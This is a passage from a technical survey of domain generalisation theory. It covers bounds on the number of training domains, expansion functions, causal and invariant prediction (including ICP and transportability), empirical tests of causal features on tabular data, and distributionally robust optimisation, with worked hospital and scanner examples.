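They also prove that no method can do better than order $(D+\log(1/\delta))/N$, so $D$ determines the number of domains needed up to logarithmic factors. The match is not quite exact, because the proof of the lower bound adds a few domains to the family and uses a slightly stricter threshold than $\tau$.

The dimension is at most of order $d\log(1/\alpha)$, where $d$ is the VC dimension of $H$. The blood-score rules, which have $d=1$, show where the logarithm comes from. Their VC dimension is 1 because a threshold can label any one score either way but cannot label a lower score ill and a higher one healthy. Shattering $k$ domains takes $2^k$ thresholds, each with a different pattern of passes and failures. Between each threshold and the next, at least one domain must switch between pass and failure, which requires more than a share $\alpha$ of that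 domain's patients to have scores between the two thresholds. Each domain can therefore switch fewer than $1/\alpha$ times, and all $k$ domains together fewer than $k/\alpha$ times. So $2^k-1<k/\alpha$, and $k$ can grow only about as fast as $\log(1/\alpha)$.

The dimension $D$ is much smaller when domains are similar. Suppose there are ten typical hospitals, and every other hospital resembles one of them so closely that no rule's error differs by more than $\alpha/2$ between the two. Then $D$ is at most ten, however complex the rules are. $D$ is hard to compute in practice, as Dwork, Hu and Shao acknowledge, so the theorem shows what determines the number of domains needed but can rarely be used to calculate it. It also gives no guarantee if no single rule is good enough everywhere, for instance because two groups of hospitals define the disease differently.

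### Domains chosen by an adversary

Assuming a meta-distribution is hard to defend when a model trained on data from research hospitals is used in remote clinics. *Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) drops this assumption and lets an adversary choose both the training domains and the test domain. No method can then guarantee a low error, since the training hospitals might all be alike and the clinic quite different, so the paper offers a relative guarantee instead. It considers the rules whose error is at most $\tau$ in every training domain, and guarantees that the learned rule's error in the test domain is at most $\epsilon$ higher than that of the worst of these rules. In the table, thresholds 1 and 2 meet the condition at hospital A, so the guarantee for hospital B is an error of at most 40% plus $\epsilon$. Adding a third training hospital that ruled out threshold 2 would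 lower this bound to 20% plus $\epsilon$.

If some rule has an error of at most $\tau-\alpha$ in every training domain, the number of labelled examples needed in the worst case is, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{\tau}{\alpha^2}\,N\left(d+\log\frac1\delta\right).$$

The requirement grows with the number of domains $N$ because a bad rule may fail in only one of them. It falls sharply if the learner may keep rules that fail in a small share $\gamma$ of the training domains, because $1/\gamma$ then replaces $N$. With 1,000 hospitals and $\gamma=5\%$, the factor drops from 1,000 to 20. Any rule still to be eliminated fails in more than 5% of the hospitals, so a modest random sample of hospitals will reveal the failure. The guarantee is weaker, however, because more rules remain and the worst of them may be worse.

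In the worst case, labelled examples from the test domain do not reduce the training data needed until there are on the order of $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\epsilon^2$ of them, which is about enough to learn from the test domain alone. For $d=100$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, that is on the order of 10,000 examples. The proof uses specially constructed rules and domains, so a small sample may be more useful in practice. Even fifty diagnoses from the clinic could show that a model is failing there.

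These results concern the number of examples, not the number of domains. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu show that when domains are drawn from a meta-distribution, the total number of labels need not grow with the number of domains, as long as failure in a small fixed share of new domains is acceptable. The number of domains must still be large enough for the shattering dimension, but a fixed number of labels can be spread over many hospitals, with only a few from each.

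Methods designed for small samples also need training domains similar to the test domains. Zheng (2026), in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?*, bounds the test error by the training error plus two terms. The first reflects the instability of learning from few examples. Stronger regularisation (a penalty on complex rules) is meant to reduce it, although the proof of its rate contains an unexplained rescaling. The second is proportional to the average distance between the training and test domains, which training cannot reduce. For a loss between 0 and 1, this second term alone exceeds 1 once the average distance passes 0.35 (the maximum is 0.83), making the bound uninformative however the model was trained.

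### How much a feature may vary in new domains

Counting domains leaves out how different they are. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, measure this for one feature at a time, where a feature $\phi$ is any number computed from the input. Its variation over a set of domains $\mathcal{E}$ is

$$V(\phi,\mathcal{E})=\max_y\ \sup_{e,e'\in\mathcal{E}}\ \rho\big(P^e(\phi\mid y),\,P^{e'}(\phi\mid y)\big).$$

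Here $\rho$ is a distance between distributions, such as total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. A feature has low variation if, within each class, its distribution is similar across all domains. It is informative if its distribution differs clearly between classes in every domain.

An expansion function $s$ links the variation seen in training to the variation possible elsewhere. For every sufficiently informative feature, it must satisfy

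$$V(\phi,\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}})\le s\big(V(\phi,\mathcal{E}_{\text{train}})\big).$$

The function must be increasing, with $s(x)\ge x$, and must approach zero as $x$ does. An informative feature that varies little across the training domains therefore varies little across all domains. If no such function exists, Ye and colleagues call the problem unlearnable.

When the classifier is linear in its features, its worst-case loss over all domains provably exceeds its worst-case loss in training by at most a constant times $s(V)$, where $V$ is the largest variation of any weighted combination of the features. Checking each feature separately is not enough, because a combination can vary even when the individual features do not. For example, two features may each be $+1$ or $-1$ half the time in both of two domains, but if they always agree in one domain and always disagree in the other, their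 sum is $\pm 2$ in the first and $0$ in the second.

The expansion function has an exact form for Colored MNIST, an artificial test in which a model must tell low handwritten digits from high ones, and the digit's colour also predicts the label. Domains differ in the share of images whose colour predicts the wrong label. The function multiplies the training variation by the range of this share over all domains, divided by its range over the training domains. With training domains at 10% and 20% and a test domain at 90%, the multiplier is 0.8/0.1, or 8. Adding a third training domain at 15% would leave it at 8, but adding one at 50% would cut it to 2. If every training domain were at 10%, the relation between colour and label would not vary in training, and no expansion function would exist, however many domains there were.

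The expansion function is much harder to find for real data. Ye and colleagues computed about two million features from image classifiers trained on Office-Home, a collection of pictures of everyday objects in four styles. Some uninformative features barely varied in the training styles but varied a great deal in the others. Once they excluded the least informative features, they could draw an expansion function through the rest. They needed the test domains to do this, so someone with only the training domains has to assume a function.

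### Defining and collecting domains

Domains should be counted by the unit that will be new when the model is in use. If the model will be used in new hospitals, fifty scanners in five hospitals count as five domains, because scanners in one hospital share patients, staff and protocols. If it will be used in the same five hospitals but on new scanners, the scanner is the better unit. Recording the hospital, device, date and patient for every example takes little effort and allows the unit to be chosen later.

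Pooling the sources without domain labels can select the wrong rule even with unlimited data. In an example from Dwork, Hu and Shao, one rule has an error of 30% in every domain, while another has no errors in half of the domains and 50% in the rest. ERM picks the second rule because its average error is 25%. That is correct if the average is what matters, but without domain labels we can't see that the rule is no better than chance in half of the domains. Similarly, pooling equal parts of the coloured digits at 10% and 20% makes a single domain at 15%, in which colour looks perfectly stable. Methods such as invariant risk minimisation, which has its own requirements for the number of domains, need the sources kept apart.

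With a fixed budget, adding domains usually helps more than collecting extra data from each, once each has enough data to show whether a rule works there. Common image benchmarks such as Office-Home have only four domains, which leaves three for training if one is held out. A rule that fails in 60% of domains still has a 6.4% chance of working in three randomly chosen ones. A rule that fails in one domain in twenty would need to be tested in 59 randomly chosen domains before its chance of working in all of them fell below 5%.

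Diversity and random sampling can conflict. Deliberately including the oldest scanner, the youngest patients and the most remote clinic widens the range of variation seen in training, which helps under the expansion-function analysis. But hospitals chosen this way are not a random sample, so the share of them where a model fails no longer estimates the share among hospitals in general. One solution is to choose varied hospitals for training and draw a separate random sample for testing.

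The way people collect or divide the data can also create spurious features. If 80% of the patients from one hospital are ill and 20% of those from another, any mark that identifies the hospital, such as a stamp in the corner of the scan, predicts illness in the pooled data, even though it predicts nothing within each hospital. Collecting ill and healthy patients in the same proportion at every site, or weighting them to match, removes the link between the mark and illness.

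Selection by outcome is harder to notice. Suppose that 10% of people have an infection and 10% have a fracture, independently, and that hospitals admit everyone with either condition and nobody else. Among admitted patients, everyone without a fracture has an infection, but only 10% of those with a fracture do. A fracture therefore looks like strong evidence against infection, though it is no evidence in the general population. Every hospital with this admission policy shows the same relation, so adding more hospitals would make the relation look more reliable. Only data that include people the hospitals did not admit, such as results from a screening programme, would reveal the error.

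## Predicting from the causes of the target

A relation that holds in every training domain can still be an artefact of data collection, like the link between fractures and infections among admitted patients. Causal methods look for relations that have a reason to persist, starting with the process that determines the target.

### Independent mechanisms

In a structural equation model every variable has its own mechanism, so the joint distribution splits into one factor per variable, each conditional on that variable's direct causes:

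$$P(x_1,\dots,x_p,y)=P(y\mid \mathrm{pa}(Y))\prod_{j=1}^{p}P(x_j\mid \mathrm{pa}(X_j)).$$

Under the assumption of independent causal mechanisms, a change in one factor gives no reason to expect a change in another, and knowing one factor gives no information about the others. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) illustrates the assumption with the task of predicting from a genome how cells will splice its gene transcripts. The basic splicing machinery is probably much the same across species even though the genomes differ, so a model of the machinery might carry over from one species to another.

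If a new domain changes any mechanisms except that of $Y$, $P(Y\mid \mathrm{Pa}(Y))$ stays the same. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) recounts that the economist Trygve Haavelmo recognised this in 1943. In the earlier lung example, the relation between dust exposure $X_1$ and lung damage $Y$ stays the same when dust levels change and when the scanner changes.

A missing cause does no harm if it is independent of the recorded causes and has the same distribution everywhere, because it then acts as part of the noise. Otherwise the relation can change. Suppose smoking, $H$, also damages the lungs but the hospitals do not record it:

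$$X_1 \leftarrow cH + N_1,\qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + H + N_Y,$$

where $H$, $N_1$ and $N_Y$ all have variance 10. At a hospital where smokers tend to work in dusty jobs ($c=1$), regressing damage on dust gives a coefficient of 1.5, because dust exposure is also a sign of smoking. Where smokers tend to avoid such jobs ($c=-1$), the coefficient is 0.5. Dust and smoking do the same damage in both places.

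### When the causal predictor is the best choice

Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, proved that a stable relation is also the safest one to use. Let $S$ be a set of features for which $P(Y\mid X_S)$ is the same in all training domains, and let $f_S(x)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_S=x_S]$. Let $\mathcal{P}_S$ contain every test distribution with this same conditional, apart from a technical condition on densities. Then, for squared error,

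$$f_S\in\arg\min_f\ \sup_{P\in\mathcal{P}_S}\ \mathbb{E}_P\big[(Y-f(X))^2\big].$$

This is because, for every allowed domain, there is another with the same joint distribution of $X_S$ and $Y$ in which the remaining features add no information about $Y$, such as a hospital whose scanner produces pure noise. No predictor has lower risk than $f_S$ in this second domain, and $f_S$ has the same risk in both because it uses only $X_S$. So the risk of any other predictor $f$ in the second domain is at least as high as the risk of $f_S$ in the first.

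The direct causes of $Y$ form such a set. For linear models there is a stronger result, which *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023) credits to Nicolai Meinshausen: if interventions can set every variable except $Y$ to any value, the causal predictor is the only solution. Suppose $Y\leftarrow\beta^\top X+N_Y$ and an intervention sets the features to $x$. A rule with coefficients $b$ then has an expected squared error of

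$$\mathrm{Var}(N_Y)+\big((\beta-b)^\top x\big)^2,$$

and unless $b=\beta$, some $x$ makes this as large as one likes, as the broken scanner did for any rule that used its score.

For the causal predictor, the guarantee depends on these conditions:

- The features include all direct causes of $Y$, and no unrecorded variable affects both them and $Y$.
- The test domain leaves the mechanism of $Y$ alone, including the distribution of its noise.
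- The training data determine the rule wherever the test inputs lie, either because the inputs overlap or because the rule has a known form, such as a straight line.
- The other mechanisms may change without limit.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues stress that training data cannot show whether the relation will hold in the test domain. They doubt that anyone can prove a useful result about domain generalisation without assuming that it will hold, or making a similar assumption.

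The last condition explains why the causal predictor can be a poor choice in practice. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020) note in *A causal framework for distribution generalization* that other predictors can have a lower worst-case risk when interventions are bounded. Suppose scanners never reverse the score and differ only in their noise, whose variance is at most 10. The rule $\tfrac12X_1+\tfrac12X_2$ then has an error of $\tfrac12N_Y-\tfrac12N_2$, so its mean squared error is at most 5, half that of the causal rule. Anchor regression, which guards against shifts of limited size, makes use of this.

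When shifts are large, the causal predictor can do better on average as well as in the worst case. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analysed a linear model in which an effect of the target is $Z=\gamma Y+\eta$, where $\eta$ is noise and the coefficient $\gamma$ varies randomly between domains. Pooling the training data and using all features always has a higher expected error in a new domain than the causal predictor if $\gamma$ has mean zero, and also does if the mean is nonzero but $\gamma$ varies enough.

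### Stable features that are not causes

Some effects of the target are as reliable as its causes. Suppose the hospitals also record a cough score, $X_3\leftarrow Y+N_3$, whose noise has variance 10, and the way lung damage produces coughing never changes. Predicting from $X_1$ and $X_3$ is then as stable as predicting from $X_1$ alone, and reduces the error from 10 to 5.

*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) studies a set of this kind called the stable blanket. It contains the direct causes of $Y$, the direct effects of $Y$ that the interventions cannot change either directly or through another effect of $Y$, and the other direct causes of those effects. In every allowed domain, the best predictor based on the stable blanket has a risk no higher than that of the best predictor based on the direct causes.

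Predicting from the causes of the target can be applied when people change their own features in response to a prediction. If an insurer's prices depend on a car's colour and safety features, drivers can get a lower price by choosing another colour without becoming less likely to claim, but installing safety features lowers both the price and the risk.

The stable blanket is not always the best choice in the worst case, because it can leave out an effect of $Y$ that interventions can only slightly disturb. In an example by Kühne and colleagues, $Y$ is a fair coin toss and a device reports the result. The device has two settings. In one it is always right, and in the other it is wrong some fraction of the time, say 10%. An intervention can choose the setting in any way, even depending on $Y$. The stable blanket is then empty, so its predictor always gives a probability of one half, with a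 mean squared error of 0.25. Assigning 90% probability to whichever result the device reports has an error of at most 0.09. The stable blanket would be optimal if interventions were strong enough to turn the report into noise.

Kühne and colleagues also tested these ideas on a light tunnel, a physical device with coloured lamps and sensors. The target was a yes-or-no variable computed from one infrared sensor, and an opponent chose among up to 49 ways of disturbing two other sensors. A model that used every variable did worst under large disturbances. A method that searched data from three domains for stable and predictive sets of variables selected the lamp settings and an undisturbed pair of sensors, and it had the lowest error for all but the smallest disturbances. The partial causal graph supplied with the device suggested using only the lamp settings, but tests on the data contradicted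 that graph, probably because an unrecorded influence such as background light affected all the sensors.

### Predicting causes from effects

In many prediction problems, the target causes the inputs. Schölkopf and colleagues call such predictions anticausal, and call a prediction causal if the inputs cause the target. Recognising handwritten digits is anticausal because a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image.

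Independent mechanisms are the reason to expect covariate shift when predicting a target from its causes. Even under covariate shift, the fitted rule may need adjusting, because with limited data a learner tends to pick a simple curve that fits well where the training inputs are dense but may fit badly where the new inputs are.

In the anticausal direction, the stable mechanism is $P(X\mid Y)$, and the rule for predicting $Y$ changes with $P(Y)$, as in the earlier example of coughs and infection. Schölkopf and colleagues therefore recommend modelling $P(X\mid Y)$ and computing the prediction from Bayes' rule,

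$$P'(Y\mid X)=\frac{P(X\mid Y)\,P'(Y)}{\sum_y P(X\mid y)\,P'(y)},$$

where $P'$ refers to the new domain. Only the distribution of the target then has to be estimated again.

The causal direction also affects whether unlabelled data help. If the inputs cause the target, $P(X)$ contains no information about $P(Y\mid X)$, and more unlabelled examples from the same domain should not help. If the target causes the inputs, such examples can help, as when the images fall into clusters that correspond to digits. Schölkopf and colleagues found support for this in published benchmark results, and *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) mentions similar results for language processing.

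### Invariant causal prediction

Usually nobody knows which features are the direct causes. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) turned Haavelmo's observation into a method for finding them. If the direct causes always have a stable relation to the target, then a set of features with an unstable relation cannot be the set of direct causes. Their method, invariant causal prediction (ICP), takes data from at least two domains and a significance level $\alpha$, such as 5%. For linear models it works as follows:

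1. For every subset $S$ of the features, including the empty set, regress $Y$ on $X_S$.
2. Test whether the coefficients and the variance of the errors are the same in every domain, and reject $S$ if the test finds a difference at level $\alpha$.
3. Return the features that belong to every set that passed.

With probability at least $1-\alpha$, every feature the method returns is a direct cause of $Y$, provided that no domain changes the mechanism of $Y$ and no unrecorded variable interferes. This holds because the true set of causes is one of the sets tested, and a valid test rejects it with probability at most $\alpha$. If the true set passes, any feature common to all passing sets must belong to it.

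Take the lung example with two hospitals. At hospital A, dust exposure $X_1$ has variance 10 and the scanner is normal. At hospital B, dust exposure has variance 20 and the scanner reverses the score, so that $X_2\leftarrow -Y+N_2$. The noise in $Y$ has variance 10 at both. With unlimited data, the regressions give:

| Features | Best rule at A | Best rule at B | Error variance at A | Error variance at B | Passes |
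|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | $0$ | $0$ | 20 | 30 | no |
| $X_1$ | $X_1$ | $X_1$ | 10 | 10 | yes |
| $X_2$ | $0.95X_2$ | $-0.97X_2$ | 0.95 | 0.97 | no |
| $X_1,X_2$ | $0.09X_1+0.91X_2$ | $0.09X_1-0.91X_2$ | 0.91 | 0.91 | no |

Only $\{X_1\}$ passes, so ICP returns dust exposure. The last row shows why the test must compare coefficients as well as errors. Peters and colleagues also offer a faster version, which fits one regression to the pooled data and compares only its errors between domains. With equally many patients from each hospital, the opposite relations to $X_2$ would cancel, the pooled coefficient on $X_2$ would be zero, and $\{X_1,X_2\}$ would pass. The faster version would still return $X_1$, because it is the only feature in both passing sets.

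Now suppose dust exposure has variance 10 at both hospitals. The damage then has variance 20 at both, so the empty set passes along with $\{X_1\}$. Because no feature belongs to both sets, ICP returns nothing. The reversed scanner shows that $X_2$ is not a cause, but nothing in the data shows that $X_1$ is one. ICP can identify causes only if something that affects the target, directly or indirectly, changes between the domains. Otherwise the target has the same distribution everywhere and the empty set passes. A change in one direct cause can sometimes reveal the others too. Peters and colleagues prove this for typical linear models in which all the other direct causes affect the one that changes.

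For prediction, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues proposed choosing the passing set with the lowest error instead. Here that gives $\{X_1\}$, but this choice is generally riskier. Suppose dust exposure varies as in the table but both scanners are normal. The set $\{X_1,X_2\}$ now passes too, with the same rule at both hospitals and an error of only 0.91, but its predictions would be badly wrong at any hospital with a reversed scanner. Given enough data, ICP would still return only $X_1$. With a modest sample, it could not distinguish coefficients of 0.95 and 0.97, so $\{X_2\}$ would also pass and ICP would again return nothing.

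The number of domains needed depends on what changes between them. ICP can find all the causes in a linear model with normally distributed noise if each feature has its own intervention in some domain. Two domains are enough if the noise in every feature changes by its own random factor. Domains can also come from splitting a single data set by a variable that $Y$ does not affect, such as date of birth. Splitting by $Y$ itself or one of its effects would invalidate the test.

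With $p$ features there are $2^p$ subsets, about a million for 20 features and a trillion for 40. Peters and colleagues describe some shortcuts. The search can stop as soon as the empty set or two sets with no feature in common pass, because the answer is then certain to be empty. One can also assume that there are at most a few causes, or discard features that do not help predict $Y$ in the pooled data. Even with these shortcuts, the method is unsuitable for photographs, because a single pixel is not a meaningful cause.

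### Transportability

Changed mechanisms need not be a reason to discard information. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a theory of transportability, which shows when one can measure the changed part in the new domain and combine it with what is known from the old one. They add a variable $S$ to the causal graph to label the domain, with an arrow from $S$ to each variable whose mechanism may differ. The result is a selection diagram. For example, let $X$ be a drug, $Y$ recovery and $Z$ the patient's age:

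$$S\to Z,\qquad Z\to X,\qquad Z\to Y,\qquad X\to Y.$$

According to this diagram, age affects both who takes the drug and who recovers, and two towns differ only in the ages of their patients. Suppose a randomised trial in one town has measured the recovery rate at each age, $P(y\mid \mathrm{do}(x),z)$, where $\mathrm{do}(x)$ means that the researchers set the treatment themselves. Writing $P^*$ for the other town,

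$$P^*(y\mid \mathrm{do}(x))=\sum_z P^*(y\mid \mathrm{do}(x),z)\,P^*(z\mid\mathrm{do}(x))=\sum_z P(y\mid \mathrm{do}(x),z)\,P^*(z).$$

The last step is valid because the diagram has no arrow from $S$ to $Y$, so the recovery rate at each age is the same in both towns, and because the drug does not change anyone's age. The second town therefore has to supply only the ages of its patients. If 80% of treated young patients and 40% of treated old patients recover, and the trial had equal numbers of each, the overall recovery rate among its treated patients was 60%. In a town where only 20% of patients are young, the rate would be $0.2\times0.8+0.8\times0.4=48\%$.

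If there were an arrow from $S$ to $Y$, the formula would not hold, and the second town would need its own outcome data. The important assumptions are therefore about which arrows are missing, and they come from knowledge of the subject. Schölkopf and colleagues add that the theory expresses stability through conditional independence, which leaves out some useful cases, such as when the function from causes to target stays the same but its noise changes.

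### Does robustness require a causal model?

A causal model is enough to handle many shifts, and Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that, under certain conditions, it is also necessary. They consider an agent that observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a utility. The shifts are interventions that replace a variable's value with a function of that value, such as a constant, and random mixtures of these interventions. If the agent has zero regret under all of these shifts, meaning that it always decides as well as possible, its decisions determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all variables that affect the utility. If its regret is at most a small $\delta$, its decisions determine an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to $\delta$.

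The proof looks for shifts at which the agent changes its decision. In a simplified case, a doctor must treat or not treat, and gets a utility of 1 for treating the ill or leaving the healthy alone, and 0 otherwise. An unknown share $q$ of patients are ill. A shift that makes each patient ill with probability $p$, and otherwise does nothing, raises the share to $p+(1-p)q$. Treatment becomes the best decision when that share passes one half, so if the doctor switches at $p=0.375$, then $q$ must be 0.2. To find out whether dust causes the illness, one can set everyone's dust exposure to high, then to low, and see whether the switching point moves.

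A doctor with a regret of up to 0.05 might switch anywhere between $p\approx0.34$ and $p\approx0.41$, so the switching point shows only that $q$ lies between about 0.16 and 0.24. Uncertainty this large can hide weak causal effects. In simulations with 1,000 random environments, Richens and Everitt recovered the graph less reliably as they allowed more regret.

These results limit what any learning method can do. Data from one domain generally do not show whether $X$ causes $Y$ or $Y$ causes $X$, but a system must distinguish the two to make optimal predictions under interventions on both variables. It therefore needs additional assumptions or data from other domains.

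The theorem is narrower than its title may suggest. "Learning a causal model" means that someone could work out the model from the agent's decisions under all the shifts, not that the agent stores a graph. The proof covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, excludes certain finely tuned cases, and requires the agent to have low regret under interventions on every relevant variable. An agent that copes with only a few kinds of shift may need much less causal knowledge. *General agents contain world models* (2025) suggests that generalising to new domains requires more causal knowledge than generalising to new tasks.

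### Causal features on real data

The worst-case theorem would be useful in practice if people could identify the causes and if real shifts were of the kind the theorem covers. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* They used 16 classification tasks, each divided into domains, with tabular data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics.

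Nastl and Hardt sorted the features of each task with the help of published research and a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. A wider set of "arguably causal" features also included those that plausibly affect the target and those that may both affect it and be affected by it. For diabetes, the 4 causal features out of 25 were education, former smoking, sex and marital status. The arguably causal set had 17 features, including weight and diet, which affect diabetes but also change after a diagnosis. Another 6, such as high blood pressure, were anticausal.

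They then trained about 42,000 models of many kinds across the sets of features, and selected among them by accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. In all 16 tasks, models using all features were the most accurate in both the training domains and the new ones, up to the margin of error. Models using the arguably causal features came next, and those using only the causal features came last. The loss of accuracy between domains was significantly smaller with all features in seven tasks, and smaller with causal features in only one, where the model predicted the more common answer for nearly everyone. In the five tasks with anticausal features, adding them to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domains.

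Methods designed to find stable relations did no better. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and risk extrapolation (REx) both search for rules that work equally well in every training domain. Eight tasks had enough training domains to apply them, and on all eight, both methods failed to improve on a standard model trained on the arguably causal features. Nastl and Hardt report ICP results for six tasks, and it found causes in only one of them.

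Errors in sorting features into causal and non-causal are unlikely to explain the main result. Nastl and Hardt removed causal features one at a time, added others to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of features per task. The only clear gains over using all features came in predicting whether pupils answer questions correctly, when the skill each question tested was left out of the model's inputs. That skill is almost certainly a cause of whether a pupil answers correctly, so this exception does not support selecting causal features.

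Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that the experiment had not met the conditions of the theory. They re-examined Nastl and Hardt's measurements for three tasks with some of the largest gaps between using causal features and using all features. Several "causal" features had among the largest concept shifts, including place of birth and race as predictors of income, and age as a predictor of public health insurance. Many non-causal features had little or no shift. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the features were mislabelled or unrecorded variables were interfering. But a feature could also be a cause and still show a shift when taken alone, because under the theory the relation is stable only given all the causes together.

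They also ran a simulation with a target $y=ax+s\,\mathbf{b}^\top\mathbf{r}+\text{noise}$, where $x$ is a causal feature, $\mathbf{r}$ is a group of other features, and $s$ is 1 in training. Using all features was better if $s$ stayed at 1 in the test domain, and using only $x$ was better if $s$ became $-1$. If $x$ and $\mathbf{r}$ are independent, the noise has variance 1, and $\mathbf{b}^\top\mathbf{r}$ has variance $v$, then using only $x$ gives an error of $1+v$ in both cases, while using all features gives an error of 1 when $s$ stays at 1 and $1+4v$ when it becomes $-1$. The simulation shows that features are worth using when their relation to the target is stable and not when it reverses, but it does not show that causes are the stable features, since $\mathbf{r}$ is also an input to $y$ in the equation.

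Unrecorded causes could also explain why non-causal features help, as Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Shift Happens*. In the smoking example, suppose the hospitals don't record smoking but do record blood nicotine, which measures it perfectly. Blood nicotine does not damage the lungs in that model, but it can stand in for smoking as a predictor. Predicting from dust exposure and blood nicotine together gives the same rule at every hospital, with a coefficient of 1 on each and an error of 10. With dust exposure alone, the rule learned where smokers work in dusty jobs has an error of 15 there and 35 where smokers avoid such jobs.

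The evidence that this happens in the real tasks is weaker. Reddy and colleagues infer hidden causes from several kinds of shift occurring at once, but this could also arise if the mechanism of the target differed between domains. Their estimates of concept shift in most tasks also cannot be right, because they are about 2 on a measure that cannot exceed 1 bit for a yes-or-no target.

Their accuracy figures are more informative. Averaged over eight tasks, XGBoost, a widely used decision-tree method, scored 69.9% in new domains with the causal features, 76.7% with the arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all features. A neural network scored 69.7%, 73.8% and 73.3%. Using only the causal features lowered accuracy by several points, but going from the arguably causal features to all features made little difference, slightly raising XGBoost's accuracy and slightly lowering the neural network's.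 These models had randomly chosen settings, whereas Nastl and Hardt tuned theirs, so the small differences may not mean much.

Nastl and Hardt have shown that selecting features by their likely causal role, even carefully, is a poor default for tabular data of this kind. They acknowledge that their results do not refute the worst-case theorem. Machlanski and colleagues have given good reasons to think that the theorem's conditions did not hold in these tasks, but they have not presented a real data set on which selecting causes would have worked better. Someone with data from only the training domains also cannot check whether the non-causal features will stay stable elsewhere.

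Leaving a feature out is most justified when there is a specific reason to expect its relation to the target to reverse. Nastl and Hardt mention predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital as a task where causal methods may help. In one well-known set of hospital records, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than others because doctors treated them more intensively. A model trained on those records would class patients with asthma as low-risk, and using it to decide whom to send home would deny them the treatment that had lowered their risk.

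## Guarding against larger versions of the shifts seen in training

The causal predictor keeps working however much the other mechanisms change, but when the changes are limited, a compromise such as the earlier rule $\tfrac12X_1+\tfrac12X_2$ can have a lower worst-case risk. Robust methods are designed to find such compromises. The user sets a limit on how far the test domain may differ from the training data, and the method finds the rule with the lowest worst-case risk within that limit.

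### Distributionally robust optimisation

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the worst-case risk over an uncertainty set $\mathcal{Q}$ of test distributions the user wants to prepare for. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Later work often takes $\mathcal{Q}$ to be a ball containing all distributions within a chosen distance of the training data. A radius of zero gives ERM, and increasing it makes the rule more cautious.

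The distance measure determines which shifts the ball contains. Suppose the test domain may give each training example up to five times its training weight. If a model misclassifies 8% of the training patients, those patients could make up 40% of the test domain, so the worst-case error is 40%. This set contains new proportions of the training patients but no new kinds of patient. Balls based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a common measure of how much two distributions differ, have the same limit. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) points out that they leave out every distribution with values that never occur in the reference data. A domain whose scanner produces higher scores than any in training therefore lies outside the ball, whatever its radius. Wasserstein balls include distributions with new values, because they measure how far data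 must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

In some cases the worst-case risk has a simple formula. In *Anchor regression*, Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) consider a linear rule whose features may each have extra measurement error in the test domain, independent of everything else and with variance at most $\delta$. This error raises the squared error by at most $\delta\sum_k b_k^2$, where $b_k$ are the coefficients. Minimising the training error plus this bound is ridge regression, a standard way of keeping coefficients small. In the lung example only the scanner can get noisier, and its noise variance can rise from 1 to at most 10, so the extra term is $9b^2$, where $b$ is the coefficient on the scan score. Minimising the training error plus $9b^2$ gives the rule $\tfrac12X_1+\tfrac12X_2$.

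A ball can also include too many distributions. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, warn that it can lead to overly pessimistic models, which are optimised for implausible distributions. With the fivefold weights above, for example, the worst domain might consist largely of patients with wrongly recorded diagnoses.

### Group DRO

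Domain labels offer a more realistic uncertainty set. In Group DRO, $\mathcal{Q}$ contains all mixtures of the training groups, where a group can be a domain or a combination such as "water birds on land". The error in a mixture is a weighted average of the errors in the groups, so it never exceeds the largest of them. The problem therefore reduces to

$$\min_f\ \max_{g}\ R^g(f).$$

During training, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises the weights of groups whose loss has been high. This requires group labels for all training and validation examples, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes.

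Sagawa and colleagues found that Group DRO can fail with large neural networks. Their Waterbirds training set had 4,795 pictures, of which only 56 showed water birds on land. A large network can fit every training picture, and once the training error is near zero in every group, the group weights make little difference. On a second task, predicting hair colour from celebrity photographs, Group DRO and ERM both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. With early stopping, Group DRO reached 86.0% in the worst group on Waterbirds and 88.3% on the celebrity photographs, compared with 6.7% and 25.0% for ERM, and its average accuracy was at most three points lower than ERM's.

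In these experiments the test set contained the same groups as the training set, which is the case that Group DRO covers. A new hospital is rarely a mixture of old ones. Arjovsky and colleagues proved a result that shows what this limitation means for the learned rule. When the largest group error is as low as possible, no small change to the rule can lower all of the highest errors at once. Under standard conditions, there are then weights $\lambda_e\ge 0$, not all zero, for which

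$$\sum_e \lambda_e \nabla R^e(f)=0.$$

Group DRO ends at a stationary point of a weighted average of the training errors. For linear rules and squared error, it therefore gives the same result as ordinary regression on some reweighted mixture of the training domains.

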